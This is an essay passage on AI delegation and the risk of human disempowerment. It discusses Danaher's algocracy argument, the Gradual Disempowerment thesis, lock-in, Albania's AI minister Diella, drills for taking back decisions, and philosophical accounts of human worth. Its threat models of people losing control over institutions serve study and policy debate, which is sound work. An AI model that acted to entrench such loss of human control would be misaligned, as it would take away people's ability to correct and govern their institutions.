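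Much of people's reluctance to delegate may therefore disappear if they come to trust the software. The survey can't show this directly, because participants considered imaginary tasks at a single point in time, and people may distrust an AI for reasons other than its mistakes. The participants were also unusually comfortable with AI (62% had a positive view of it), and people who dislike AI might give more weight to doing things themselves.

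People who wanted at least some automation also described how the AI should do the task. In about two-thirds of the usable answers, they asked for help or collaboration, and in nearly half they asked the AI to carry out the task itself; some asked for both. Only 8.8% explicitly kept the right to review, approve or override what it did. That right could protect people from a bad flight booking or an unwanted email, but it wouldn't restore what the translator has lost, since she already approves every poem.

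## Self-rule: whether a society that delegates can take its decisions back

A person who regrets delegating something to an AI can often stop on her own. The translator can resign if she can't bear to approve another poem. But a café owner can't stop her government from using software to choose whose taxes to investigate. To take that decision back, she needs to act with other citizens, through an election, a court or a protest. A society rules itself to the extent that its members can influence the decisions that bind them and change how those decisions are made. Software could weaken both abilities even if every program did exactly what its owners wanted.

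### Danaher's argument about algorithmic government

Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), uses "algocracy" for a system of government in which software collects and sorts the information behind public decisions, and so limits what people can do and understand. Nobody has to imagine robots seizing power. He argues:

1. A legitimate procedure for making public decisions must allow people to take part in it and to understand it.
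2. Growing reliance on algorithms leaves people less room to do either.
3. So growing reliance on algorithms threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

He models the argument on Estlund's objection to rule by those who know best. Under the first premise, both procedure and results matter. Someone who cared only about accurate verdicts might have to approve of cruelty to witnesses if it improved accuracy. If only procedure mattered, we might have to accept a disastrous decision because everybody had received a respectful hearing.

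Suppose the tax authority's program selects the café owner for investigation. She knows that it looks for likely tax evaders and that it finds more of them than inspectors did. Danaher thinks the state owes her more than this, because it can't treat her as an equal while coercing her on grounds she can't examine. She should be able to find out, for example, that the program counts cash takings against her, and to argue that it shouldn't, though she needn't understand every line of code.

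Governments could avoid the problem by choosing software that people can follow, but Danaher gives three reasons why this is difficult. Companies protect their programs as trade secrets, and tax authorities keep theirs secret for fear that evaders will learn to avoid detection. People often can't tell why a program that learns from data produced a result. And each new program runs on top of older ones that other teams wrote, so a person who understands one part may not understand the whole.

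He looks for ways to keep these systems without shutting citizens out, because they can do good. A tax authority with too few inspectors may collect far more money with software, and a carefully built program may be less biased than the officials it replaces. His later chapter, *Freedom in an Age of Algocracy*, argues that government by algorithm can liberate people as well as enslave them.

A human reviewer can check a program's decision only if she can follow its reasoning, and a judge who asks experts to explain that reasoning has to take their word. Drugs or implants that improved people's thinking might help citizens keep up with the experts, but not with a program that compares billions of records. If citizens recorded their dealings with officials, they could see how an inspector treated the café owner, but not why the program chose her.

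The last remedy Danaher considers is to give everyone a personal AI that explains the government's software. In 2016 he objected that most people couldn't build one, that they would lack the state's data, and that they might simply start deferring to the assistant. The first objection is much weaker now that anyone can ask a language model to explain a tax rule, but the second is still strong. If the authority keeps its reasons secret, the assistant has to guess, and it may give the café owner a plausible reason that had nothing to do with her case. Danaher accepts that several remedies might work together even if each fails alone. A law that forced authorities to disclose what their programs count against people would make the assistants much more useful.

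### Experts whom few people understand

Modern states already rely on knowledge that few citizens have. Most voters couldn't explain how a central bank sets interest rates or how a regulator decides that a drug is safe, yet few think this makes the decisions illegitimate. If Danaher's first premise implies that algorithmic decisions are illegitimate, it seems to imply the same about central banks' decisions.

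Danaher answers that dependence on experts is a compromise people should overcome if they can. He also thinks software may widen the gap between those who control large collections of data and everyone else. But his argument would be stronger with a weaker premise, that some experts independent of the decision-makers must be able to check the evidence. Few residents of Flint, the Michigan city that later gave up its pipe-finding software, could have tested their own water for lead. In 2015 officials insisted that the water was safe, and a local paediatrician and a team of university engineers showed that it wasn't. The residents didn't need to understand the chemistry, because people who did, and who didn't work for the officials, could get the evidence and publish it.

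On this weaker premise, a public decision needs critics who understand it and don't depend on the government, and citizens need a way to act on what the critics find. Much government software could meet these conditions, but not a program that only its supplier can inspect. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno similarly contrast handing a decision to a doctor or lawyer, whom people can challenge and hold to account, with handing it to a language model, which may supply a complete answer for which no profession is responsible.

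### Why institutions have needed people

The café owner has some protection even from decisions she can't understand, because the state needs her taxes. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that institutions have served people largely because the institutions depended on them, and that AI could end this dependence without anyone intending it. People also steer institutions deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. But the dependence may matter more, and it is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

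Firms pay people to work, and people spend their wages on what they want. Pay for work has made up about 60% of American national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. If software does most of the work, more of the income goes to its owners, and firms have less reason to produce what everyone else needs.

States have needed taxpayers, officials and soldiers. A government that depends on skilled workers has a reason to pay for schools, and one that orders its troops to fire on a crowd has to worry that they will refuse. Harari made a similar point about mass armies and factories. Kulveit and colleagues support it with the example of oil states, which can ignore their citizens more easily because they don't need to tax them. They can also use the oil money to keep the army and the elite loyal. A state that lived on taxes from AI companies and policed its streets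 with machines might behave the same way.

Ideas have so far depended on people to repeat them. A sect that ruins its members' lives eventually runs short of members, which limits the damage it can do. If AI systems write and recommend most of what people read, and also respond to one another's output, a harmful idea could keep spreading without human followers. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno point out that once AI advice has shaped how people behave, records of their behaviour no longer show how they would have behaved without it. If a government asked its citizens whether they still approved of its software, the software might already have helped to form their opinions.

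These institutions may not correct one another, even if the state steps in when the economy stops serving people. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen £15,000 a year. The payment replaces lost wages, but it leaves citizens dependent on a government that no longer depends on them. If they went on strike, nothing would stop, and the government could threaten to withhold their payments. Kulveit and colleagues argue that such a remedy shifts the burden onto the state just when the state is losing its own reasons to serve people. Companies could also spend their growing wealth on changing the law and public opinion.

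The process could stop at *relative disempowerment*, in which people are richer than ever but decide very little. It could also go on to *absolute disempowerment*, in which they can't reliably get food or energy because machines have outbid them for land and electricity. Either could happen without any AI seeking power, even if every program faithfully carried out its instructions and the people giving them responded to ordinary pressures.

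### Three grocery chains

To see how those pressures work, suppose three grocery chains each make £10 million a year and employ people to decide which farms to buy from. Purchasing software would save a chain £1 million in salaries and let it cut its prices, taking £1 million of profit from each rival that still used people.

| Chains using software | Profit of each chain with software | Profit of each chain without |
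|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | £10 million |
| 1 | £13 million | £9 million |
| 2 | £12 million | £8 million |
| 3 | £11 million | – |

Each chain gains £3 million by switching, whatever the others do, so all three switch. Each board can defend its decision to its shareholders. But no person now chooses which farms survive, and nobody decided that people should stop making that choice.

If one chain alone went back to human buyers, its profit would fall from £11 million to £8 million. If all three did, each would lose only £1 million. The public could therefore bring back human buyers at fairly low cost, but only through a law or agreement that bound every chain. Going back gets harder each year as experienced buyers retire and farms change their systems to suit the software. Each chain also has a reason to spend up to £1 million a year lobbying against the law. Kulveit and colleagues expect most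 restrictions of this kind to be stopgaps, because firms will try to get round them and countries without them may pull ahead.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, uses railway gauges to illustrate this kind of *lock-in*, in which a choice becomes hard to reverse because so much else depends on it. American railways once had more than twenty incompatible gauges. But railways also show that people can undo such choices. In 1886 the companies of the American South, which had used a wider gauge than the North, moved one rail inwards on more than 11,000 miles of track in about two days. They could do it because they had agreed on a date and employed thousands of men who knew how to move a rail. The grocery chains would also need an agreement and people who still knew the work.

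### Votes, property and AI advocates

In this argument, everyone keeps the vote. Norway was a stable democracy long before oil companies found a large field off its coast in 1969, and it has remained one, so institutions can outlast some of the reasons governments had for creating them. But Norway still needs its people's work and taxes their wages, so it is only a partial test. Kulveit and colleagues worry that elections will continue while ministers rely on AI to tell them what the law is and what new laws should contain. Voters could still replace the minister, and the new minister could order a change, but somebody in the ministry would have to know how to carry it out.

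People could also live on what they own. If machines do all the work, a family with shares in the companies that own the machines may do very well. Kulveit and colleagues cite a counterexample from Beren Millidge: the English landed aristocracy entered the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. But the aristocrats kept much of their wealth, so the example shows only that owners can lose influence. Many people own too little to live on in any case.

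AI might also give people more influence. One possible remedy Kulveit and colleagues list is "AI delegates" that would argue for a person's interests. A program that read every draft law on the café owner's behalf, and objected to the ones that would harm her, might give her more influence than she has ever had. Like a client with a good lawyer, she wouldn't need to know the law, but she would have to be able to tell whether the program was serving her and dismiss it if it wasn't. Loyal advocates wouldn't be enough to solve the grocery chains' problem, because each customer's advocate would send him to the cheapest shop. The advocates would also have to be able to make binding agreements with one another.

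### Slow adoption and resistance

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the idea that society will lose control because machines become so capable. They argue that an invention can appear quickly and still take decades to change how people work. Factories took about forty years to gain much from electricity because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep control by familiar means, such as audits and limits on what a program may do, and they expect supervising AI to become a larger part of many jobs. They also doubt that competition rewards firms for giving up control, since software that makes expensive mistakes is bad for business.

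The evidence since then is mixed. Claude leads a rapidly growing share of Anthropic's research, which suggests that delegation can spread very fast, at least inside a company that builds AI. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno found that most studies of adoption elsewhere ask people what they do or intend to do, and few observe whether people rely on AI for important decisions. Slow adoption gives a society time to notice a problem, but the grocery chains could take thirty years to switch and still find it hard to go back.

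Many experts take competitive pressure seriously. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025. On average, they saw a 16.6% chance that a race between AI developers or states would cause catastrophic harm within five years if nobody took new precautions. "Catastrophic" included any financial loss above $100 billion. The figure records opinions about a race to release unsafe systems, so it is weak evidence of how likely people are to lose influence over their institutions.

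Jedlička mainly objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe a society that slides towards disaster without resisting. Every feedback loop in their account makes matters worse, but people have organised against new technology in the past, as the Luddites did when they broke textile machines in 1811 and 1812. Countries also differ, so Europe's stronger labour protections might soften a shock that American workers would feel in full. People act on what they expect, too, and Jedlička uses *social singularity* for an upheaval caused by the expectation of extremely advanced AI, possibly before any such AI exists.

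This is a good reason to doubt that the process would be smooth or the same everywhere, but a weaker reason to expect resistance to succeed. The Luddites lost, partly because the government sent thousands of soldiers against them. Hollywood's screenwriters did better in 2023, when they struck for 148 days and won limits on how studios could use AI, but the studios still needed writers. Kulveit and colleagues predict that employers' need for workers will fade, and strikes depend on that need. If they are right, people will find it easier to win protections early, while withholding their work still hurts employers.

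### When a loss becomes permanent

A society that delegates many decisions may still be able to take them back. Sienicki and Sienicki argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) that delegation alone doesn't amount to disempowerment, because people may keep the right to decide, alternatives to the software, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. In their view, disempowerment becomes an existential catastrophe only if people permanently lose meaningful influence over where civilisation is going and have no realistic way to regain it. This could happen even if people remained alive, healthy and rich.

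If they are right, how much a country delegates is a poor guide to how much danger it is in. Suppose one country lets software make 90% of its administrative decisions but could hand them back to human officials within a month. Another lets software decide only whom the police may arrest, and the police obey only the software. The second country is in far more danger, even though it has delegated much less.

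However, it is hard to tell in advance whether a loss will be permanent, and one that people reversed after sixty years would still last most of a lifetime. Sienicki and Sienicki set out what anyone predicting a permanent loss would have to show, including why each route back would fail, but they don't estimate how likely such a loss is. Kulveit and colleagues explain why several routes would become harder to use, but they don't show that all of them would close.

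### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 Albania appeared to go further than any other country in delegating government to software. Its prime minister, Edi Rama, appointed an AI system called Diella as a minister. Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025) reports that he promised tenders "100 percent free from corruption". Diella was to manage and award every public tender, according to reporter.gr's *Ράμα*, and the government gave no details of how people would oversee it.

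The system had started in January 2025 as a chatbot that helped people obtain documents from e-Albania, the state's website for public services. Its new powers were much less dramatic than the announcement. MIR Online's *Transparent, Incorruptible—and Unaccountable?* notes that procurement would not be delegated to it exclusively, and Rama himself held direct responsibility for it, according to the German broadcaster DW. Besmir Semanaj, an Albanian IT expert, told DW that there was no public evidence that Diella had become an autonomous decision-maker. In August 2026, eleven months after the appointment, IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) still reported that Diella would "eventually" help to monitor state purchases and evaluate tenders, which is a much smaller job than awarding them.

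People who can change Diella's software can corrupt its decisions, even though Rama presented it as immune to bribes. The National Agency for the Information Society, known as AKSHI, built the system and runs it. Tirana Times' *AKSHI Director Arrested in Major Corruption Probe* (2025) reports that anti-corruption investigators took action against eight people in December 2025, including the agency's director and deputy director. Prosecutors accuse senior AKSHI officials of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks. If such officials controlled a program that awarded contracts, they could change how it scored the bids and might not need to bribe anyone. The losing companies would have great difficulty finding out.

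People could still challenge the arrangement in court. The actress Anila Bisha, whose face and voice the avatar uses, sued the government for €1 million, saying she had agreed to appear as a virtual assistant, not as a minister. A court in Tirana refused to suspend Diella immediately but let the lawsuit go ahead, according to ΤΑ ΝΕΑ's *Δικαστικές περιπέτειες για την πρώτη AI υπουργό* (2026). The government continued to promote the system, and on 25 September 2026 Rama told the UN General Assembly that Albania had created Diella to make public services more accessible and the state more accountable, according to Zëri's *Rama* (2026).

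The public evidence suggests that Albania could dismiss its AI minister without stopping any tenders. The older e-Albania website would be much harder to give up. According to a speech on the Albanian Government's website, AKSHI's staff are responsible for more than 1,000 online services, and public services would "return to the stone age" if the lights went out at the agency. e-Albania mostly carries out routine tasks and leaves the important choices to people, but it shows that a state can come to depend heavily on software without handing it much judgement.

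### Testing whether decisions can come back

Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring human influence, for example by tracking how many major corporate decisions AI makes, how much money it spends unsupervised, and how complex laws have become. These figures would show how much people had handed over, but people would have to try taking decisions back to find out whether they could.

A tax authority could switch off its selection program for two weeks each year and have inspectors choose whom to investigate. If they managed half the usual number of cases, the authority would know roughly how much capacity it would lose by going back. If nobody knew where to start, it would learn that its formal power to switch the program off was of little practical use. Hospitals already practise working without their computers in case of a power cut or a cyberattack.

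A drill tests whether people have the skill and equipment to take decisions back, but they also need the power to insist on it. One sign of that power is a court, a parliament or a public campaign forcing an authority to change a program's rules over the objections of those who profited from them. Correcting one person's result is weaker evidence, since an authority can settle individual complaints without changing the rule. Flint's decision to drop its pipe-finding tool under pressure from residents is good evidence of this power, even though dropping the tool was the wrong choice for finding pipes.

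It would also help to know who else could do the work and how long the change would take. A city that can name a second supplier, or enough trained staff, is in a stronger position than one whose only expert works for the company that sells the software. These alternatives are easiest to arrange while the people who used to do the job by hand are still there to teach it.

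## Worth that does not depend on being useful

If a tax authority keeps its inspectors' skills up so that it could manage without its software, the inspectors are still useful as a backup. They would lose that use too if the authority bought a second program as the backup. Hardly anyone would conclude that the inspectors themselves now mattered less. It is harder to explain why they still matter as much, and some of the best-known explanations rest on abilities that software may come to share.

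### Three senses of purpose

In 1988 Anissa Ayala, a Californian teenager, learned that she had leukaemia. Her family could not find a matching bone-marrow donor, so her parents decided to have another child. The child would have about a one-in-four chance of matching. The baby, Marissa, was a match, and in June 1991, when she was fourteen months old, doctors used her marrow for the transplant that saved her sister's life.

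Marissa had a purpose in the sense of a *function*, because her parents had her partly to supply marrow. As she grew up, she also had *aims*, things she was trying to do, which didn't have to involve leukaemia. But someone who asks about the purpose of her life may want to know *why it matters*. Her function ended when she was a toddler. Her parents had said they would love her even if her marrow didn't match, so they evidently thought she mattered for some reason other than her function.

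In his 1957 lecture *The Meaning of Life*, the philosopher Kurt Baier distinguished the function a thing serves from the aims a person has. It is normal to ask what a gadget is for, but Baier thought that asking this of a man in a servant's uniform at a garden party would insult him by reducing him to a gadget or a slave. He was answering people who felt that science had taken away life's purpose by explaining the world without God. He thought science had taken away only a function, and people still had all their own aims. A loan officer replaced by software has also lost a function, though she may need to form new aims if she had built hers around the job.

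In *Philosophical Explanations* (1981), Robert Nozick asked whether a purpose assigned by God would be enough to give people's lives meaning. He imagined that their part in the divine plan was as trivial as fixing a dripping tap, or that God had created them as food for important travellers between galaxies. Few people would feel that being eaten gave their lives meaning, even if the plan were very important. So anyone who hopes that a wiser being or a very advanced AI will one day tell humanity its purpose would still have to ask whether that purpose was worth having.

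### Aristotle's function argument

Aristotle thought that people have a function in a different sense, as an eye does, and that it shows what a good life is. He argues in the first book of the *Nicomachean Ethics*:

1. If something has a function, its good lies in performing that function well.
2. Human beings have a function.
3. It can't be just staying alive, which plants also do, or perceiving, which animals also do.
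4. What remains is activity guided by reason.
5. So the human good is to carry out such activity well, over a complete life.

Aristotle supports the second premise, that human beings have a function, by asking whether carpenters and shoemakers could have their own work while a human being as such had none. They could, since a shoemaker has a function only because people want shoes. The third premise is that the human function must be an activity other living things don't share, which rules out perceiving because animals do it too. If software can reason, the same test should rule out reasoning.

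Aristotle believed that the gods contemplate more perfectly than people can, and in the last book of the *Ethics* he recommends contemplation partly because it is the most godlike activity, so he didn't need reasoning to be unique to humans. A flute player doesn't play any worse because someone else plays better. People also use reasoning to bring up children and settle quarrels, as part of a human way of living, and a program that does neither isn't engaged in the same activity.

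Aristotle's argument therefore still holds as an account of living well, but it doesn't establish that everyone matters. He accepted slavery and called a slave a living tool. In the *Politics* he remarked that masters would have no need of slaves if shuttles could weave by themselves, but he didn't discuss what would then become of the slaves.

### Kant on price and dignity

In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant wrote that everything has either a price or a dignity. Something has a price if an equivalent can replace it, and a dignity if nothing can. He gave skill and hard work as examples of things with a market price. His distinction applies to anyone whose work has lost its value. When a program learns to translate Hungarian poetry, it lowers the price of a translator's skill, but it doesn't reduce her dignity, because her publisher was never paying for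 that.

Kant thought people have dignity because they can set their own ends and act on moral principles that they recognise for themselves. Nobody may therefore treat another person merely as a means. A bank may employ an officer to assess loans, but it may not treat her as if she existed only to assess them.

*Goods Beyond Price and other Apparent Anachronisms* (1980) defends the view that some values are "literally beyond price". Governments still put figures on lives. When British officials decide whether to build a safer road junction, they count each death it would prevent as worth roughly £2 million. They use the same figure for a surgeon as for a man who has never worked, so they limit what the state spends without ranking people by their usefulness.

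### Where the worth comes from

People who call human worth "intrinsic" often mean that people matter for their own sake. Korsgaard (1983), in *Two distinctions in goodness*, argued that philosophers had treated two separate questions as one. The first is whether people value a thing for its own sake (*final* value) or as a means (*instrumental* value). The second is whether its value comes from the thing itself (*intrinsic* value) or from something else (*extrinsic* value).

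In *A Distinction in Value* (1999), Wlodek Rabinowicz and Toni Rønnow-Rasmussen use the example of a dress that belonged to Princess Diana. A collector may treasure it for its own sake but care nothing for an identical dress from the same shop. Its value is final, because the collector treasures it for its own sake, but also extrinsic, because it depends on who wore it. If people's worth also depended on something outside them, they could matter for their own sake and still lose their worth. For example, a man who mattered only because his family loved him would lose his worth when his last relative died.

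In *Aristotle and Kant on the Source of Value*, Korsgaard looks for a source of worth that nobody could take away. She contrasts three views of what makes an end good. A subjectivist thinks a stamp collection is good because the collector enjoys it or wants it. An objectivist such as G. E. Moore thinks goodness is a property that things have regardless of how anyone feels about them. Korsgaard finds a third view in Kant, that the collection is good because somebody has rationally chosen to care about it. By treating his stamps as worth his time, the collector also treats his own power to choose as something that can make things worthwhile. Other people have the same power, so he has to regard them as ends in themselves too.

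One weak point is that people can confer things they don't have. A registrar can marry a couple while remaining single, so perhaps a person could make stamps valuable without having any value herself. Langton (2007) asks whether, and how, someone like Maria von Herbert has value "in herself". Maria was a young Austrian who wrote to Kant in 1791 in despair at losing the man she loved, and told him in a later letter that she felt "superfluous, unnecessary". If people had value only because they valued themselves, she would have been right. Korsgaard can answer that Maria still had the capacity to value things, even in despair, but that makes worth depend on an ability again.

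### Sartre's paper-knife

In the lecture *Existentialism Is a Humanism*, Jean-Paul Sartre (1946) denied that human beings have any set purpose. A craftsman knows what a paper-knife is for before he makes it, so its *essence*, which includes its design and purpose, comes before its existence. Sartre thought there was no God to design people for a purpose, so they exist first and then make themselves into something by what they choose to do.

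A student asked Sartre whether to join the Free French in England or stay with his mother, who lived only for him. Sartre told him that he was free and had to choose, because no general rule could settle the question. Sartre thought this view of people was the only one compatible with their dignity, since it didn't turn them into objects.

On Sartre's view, a loan officer who lost her job to software would lose something she did, but the job never determined who she was. He also assumes that if people had a maker, they would have a set purpose, which is doubtful. Marissa Ayala's parents conceived her with a purpose in mind, and she was still as free as anyone else to make something of her life.

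### The Catholic account

Catholic teaching holds that people matter because God made them. Pope Leo XIV devoted an encyclical, a formal letter of teaching, to "safeguarding the human person in the time of artificial intelligence". According to the Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), he signed it on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*. In that letter on industrial labour, Leo XIII condemned employers who valued workers only for their physical strength.

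The Vatican had already applied this teaching to AI in *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note issued under Pope Francis. The note warns that people who compare human intelligence too closely with AI may start to value one another for the work they can do. It holds that a person's worth rests on being created in the image of God, and that an unconscious person has as much of it as anyone else. It also warns that sick people could become lonelier if machines replaced the staff who look after them, and it rejects using AI to decide who gets medical treatment mainly on grounds of cost or efficiency. That objection would apply even if the software were accurate, because a hospital that predicted perfectly which patients would return to work would still wrong the others if it treated them last for that reason.

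Baier thought that a God who made people to serve a purpose would be treating them as gadgets. Catholics can reply with *Gaudium et Spes* (1965), in which the Second Vatican Council called human beings the only creatures on earth that God wanted for their own sake. In Korsgaard's terms, this worth is final even though it comes from God. People who don't believe in God can't accept that source, but they may agree that hospitals shouldn't rank patients by their efficiency.

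### Dataism

If people matter because they process data, better processors will make them matter less. Yuval Noah Harari describes such a view in *Homo Deus* and calls it *Dataism*. A Dataist, he explains, may regard the whole human species as "a single data-processing system, with individual humans serving as its chips". In this view, history is the process of making the system more efficient. A large city can process more data than a small village because more people live there, and people who think in different ways can find solutions that similar people would miss. More connections between people and the freedom to exchange information also help.

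According to *More Than Human* in The American Scholar, a Dataist would also connect cars, refrigerators and chickens to the network, and would regard blocking the flow of data as the greatest sin. For Dataists, humans used to be special because nothing else processed data as well, but that reason no longer holds once algorithms do it better.

The argument depends on the assumption that a thing's value is its contribution to processing data. Describing people as chips may be useful, but a Dataist needs some further reason to conclude that people matter because they process data. A heating engineer may find it useful to describe each person in an office as a heater that gives off about 100 watts, but doesn't conclude that people matter because they give off heat.

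Harari doesn't endorse Dataism. He presents his scenarios as "possibilities rather than prophecies", asks whether life is really just data processing, and calls for an urgent critical examination of Dataist dogma. But he thinks Dataism could win, and Publishers Weekly's review of *Homo Deus* says he builds a strong case for a future in which humans play an insignificant role or have died out.

### An infant and a man with dementia

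Neither an infant nor a grandfather with severe dementia can reason about what to do. On Aristotle's account, the infant may one day live well, but the grandfather no longer can. Even if that is true, it doesn't settle whether either of them matters now. Aristotle's politics offered infants little protection, since he wanted a law against rearing deformed children.

Kant regarded children as persons from birth, although they can't yet act on moral principles. One explanation is that they will be able to later, but a prince who will be king can't yet give a king's orders, and this explanation doesn't cover a grandfather with dementia who won't recover. Korsgaard argues in *Fellow Creatures* (2018) that the subject with moral standing is a whole person, who lives through infancy and perhaps dementia. This accounts reasonably well for both the infant and the grandfather, but it is less convincing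 for a child born with brain damage so severe that she will never be able to reason.

Her book also gives a broader answer. People who pursue what is good for them treat it as mattering, and they do so simply as creatures for whom things can go well or badly. Infants, people with dementia and dogs are such creatures too. On this view, people don't lose their worth by being useless, but this worth is not unique to humans.

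Hedonists also think anyone who can suffer matters. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value*, they hold that only pleasure is intrinsically good and only pain intrinsically bad, a view that has had supporters since Epicurus. The grandfather's pleasure in a warm bath therefore matters as much as a banker's. But hedonists seem to value the pleasure more than the man. If he died painlessly and another patient enjoyed the bath just as much, the total pleasure would be the same. Kant, by contrast, thought nothing could replace a person.

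Only the Dataist view does worse on this test than Sartre's. Sartre held that a person is the sum of his actions, and an infant has hardly acted. A Dataist would value the grandfather only as long as his decline produced medical data that researchers still needed. The Catholic account includes both the infant and the grandfather without adjustment, because it does not base their worth on what they can do.

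### An AI that reasons better than any human

If an AI proved harder theorems than any mathematician and gave better moral advice than any philosopher, a Dataist would have to rank it above people. Kant wouldn't, because in his view a professor has no more dignity than a slow learner, and a brilliant machine would likewise have no more than a human being.

Kant might, however, have to give the machine equal dignity, because he wrote about rational beings in general and even speculated about the inhabitants of other planets. To qualify, an AI would need to set its own ends and recognise duties, not just give good advice about them. On Korsgaard's broader view, an AI would have worth of its own if things could go well or badly for it. An AI with no feelings or interests would therefore have no such worth even if it outperformed everyone, while a much less intelligent one that could suffer would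 have some.

Sartre's contrast between people and a paper-knife seems to exclude an AI, since a company made it for a purpose. But if it could reject that purpose and choose others, it would have the freedom he valued in people. The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* excludes AI more firmly. It treats AI as a product of human intelligence, so however well an AI reasoned, it would not share the dignity of people created in God's image. If an AI did suffer, this account might leave out someone who mattered.

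People wouldn't lose any dignity by sharing it with machines, but they could lose influence. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom discuss minds that companies could copy cheaply. If a program with equal dignity had an equal vote in Austria, its owner could make ten million copies, which would outnumber the country's roughly nine million people.

### Worth without anything to do

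A man who has lost his job and wants something to do may get little comfort from hearing that he has dignity. He had it when he was working, and it doesn't give him a reason to get up in the morning. Maria von Herbert had the same difficulty when she wrote to Kant. He answered her first letter with a lecture on honesty and never answered the one in which she called herself superfluous.

Lacking a role can do people serious harm. In *Marienthal* (1933), Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel described an Austrian village whose textile factory had closed. The villagers had far more free time, yet loans from the workers' library fell by about half between 1929 and 1931. Most villagers were also very poor, so the study can't show how they would have lived on a comfortable income. But it suggests that people who lose their work don't automatically find other aims, though Baier's distinction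 might lead one to hope they would.

Those who defend this kind of worth can admit that it doesn't give people something to do and was never meant to. They can turn to Aristotle for that, since he thought living well consisted of activity. People can have a role without being useful to an employer, through activities they value for their own sake and through others who want them in particular. Believing in their own worth still affects how they look for a role. Someone who believes it can take up the cello because they want to play it, without having to prove that they deserve to eat.

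One person's worth can also give other people something to do. If the grandfather matters, his grandson has a reason to sit with him, even on days when the grandfather doesn't recognize him. A Kantian would add that the grandson has a duty to help others and to develop his own talents. But machines could do much of the helping, so neither duty guarantees that he will feel needed.

### Worth without bargaining power

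The other objection is that worth doesn't protect anybody. Institutions may stop looking after people they no longer need, however much those people matter. In an extreme case, officials in Nazi Germany sent psychiatric hospitals forms that asked, among other things, what work each patient could do. Doctors used the completed forms to choose whom to kill, and the programme murdered more than 70,000 people between January 1940 and August 1941.

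Part of the reply comes from the same history. On 3 August 1941 Clemens August von Galen, the Catholic bishop of Münster, preached against the killings. He warned that if the state could kill unproductive people, nobody would be safe once old or infirm. Three weeks later Hitler ordered the gassings of patients to stop. Historians disagree about how much the sermon contributed, and the killing soon continued by starvation and drugs. Belief in the patients' worth had some political force even under a dictatorship, but it didn't save most of the victims.

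Such beliefs protect people better when institutions enforce them. The first article of the West German constitution of 1949 declares human dignity inviolable. In 2010 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court relied on that article, together with the principle of the welfare state, to rule that everyone in need has a right to a minimum income that covers food, shelter and some participation in social life. They don't have to threaten a strike or show that they are useful to anyone to receive it.

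A critic can answer that voters support benefits partly because they might need them between jobs, and that this support could fade if hardly anyone worked. The claim that people have worth doesn't rule this out, but it gives voters and judges a reason to keep the protections when self-interest no longer does. People who share that reason can demand votes, property or legal rights to help secure those protections.

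German law hasn't completely separated worth from usefulness either. In 2019 the same court struck down the harshest benefit cuts but allowed the state to withhold up to 30% of the standard payment from people who refused reasonable work without good cause. The rule depends on such work being available. If software did nearly all of it, Germany would have to decide what else, if anything, it could ask of people in return for their income.
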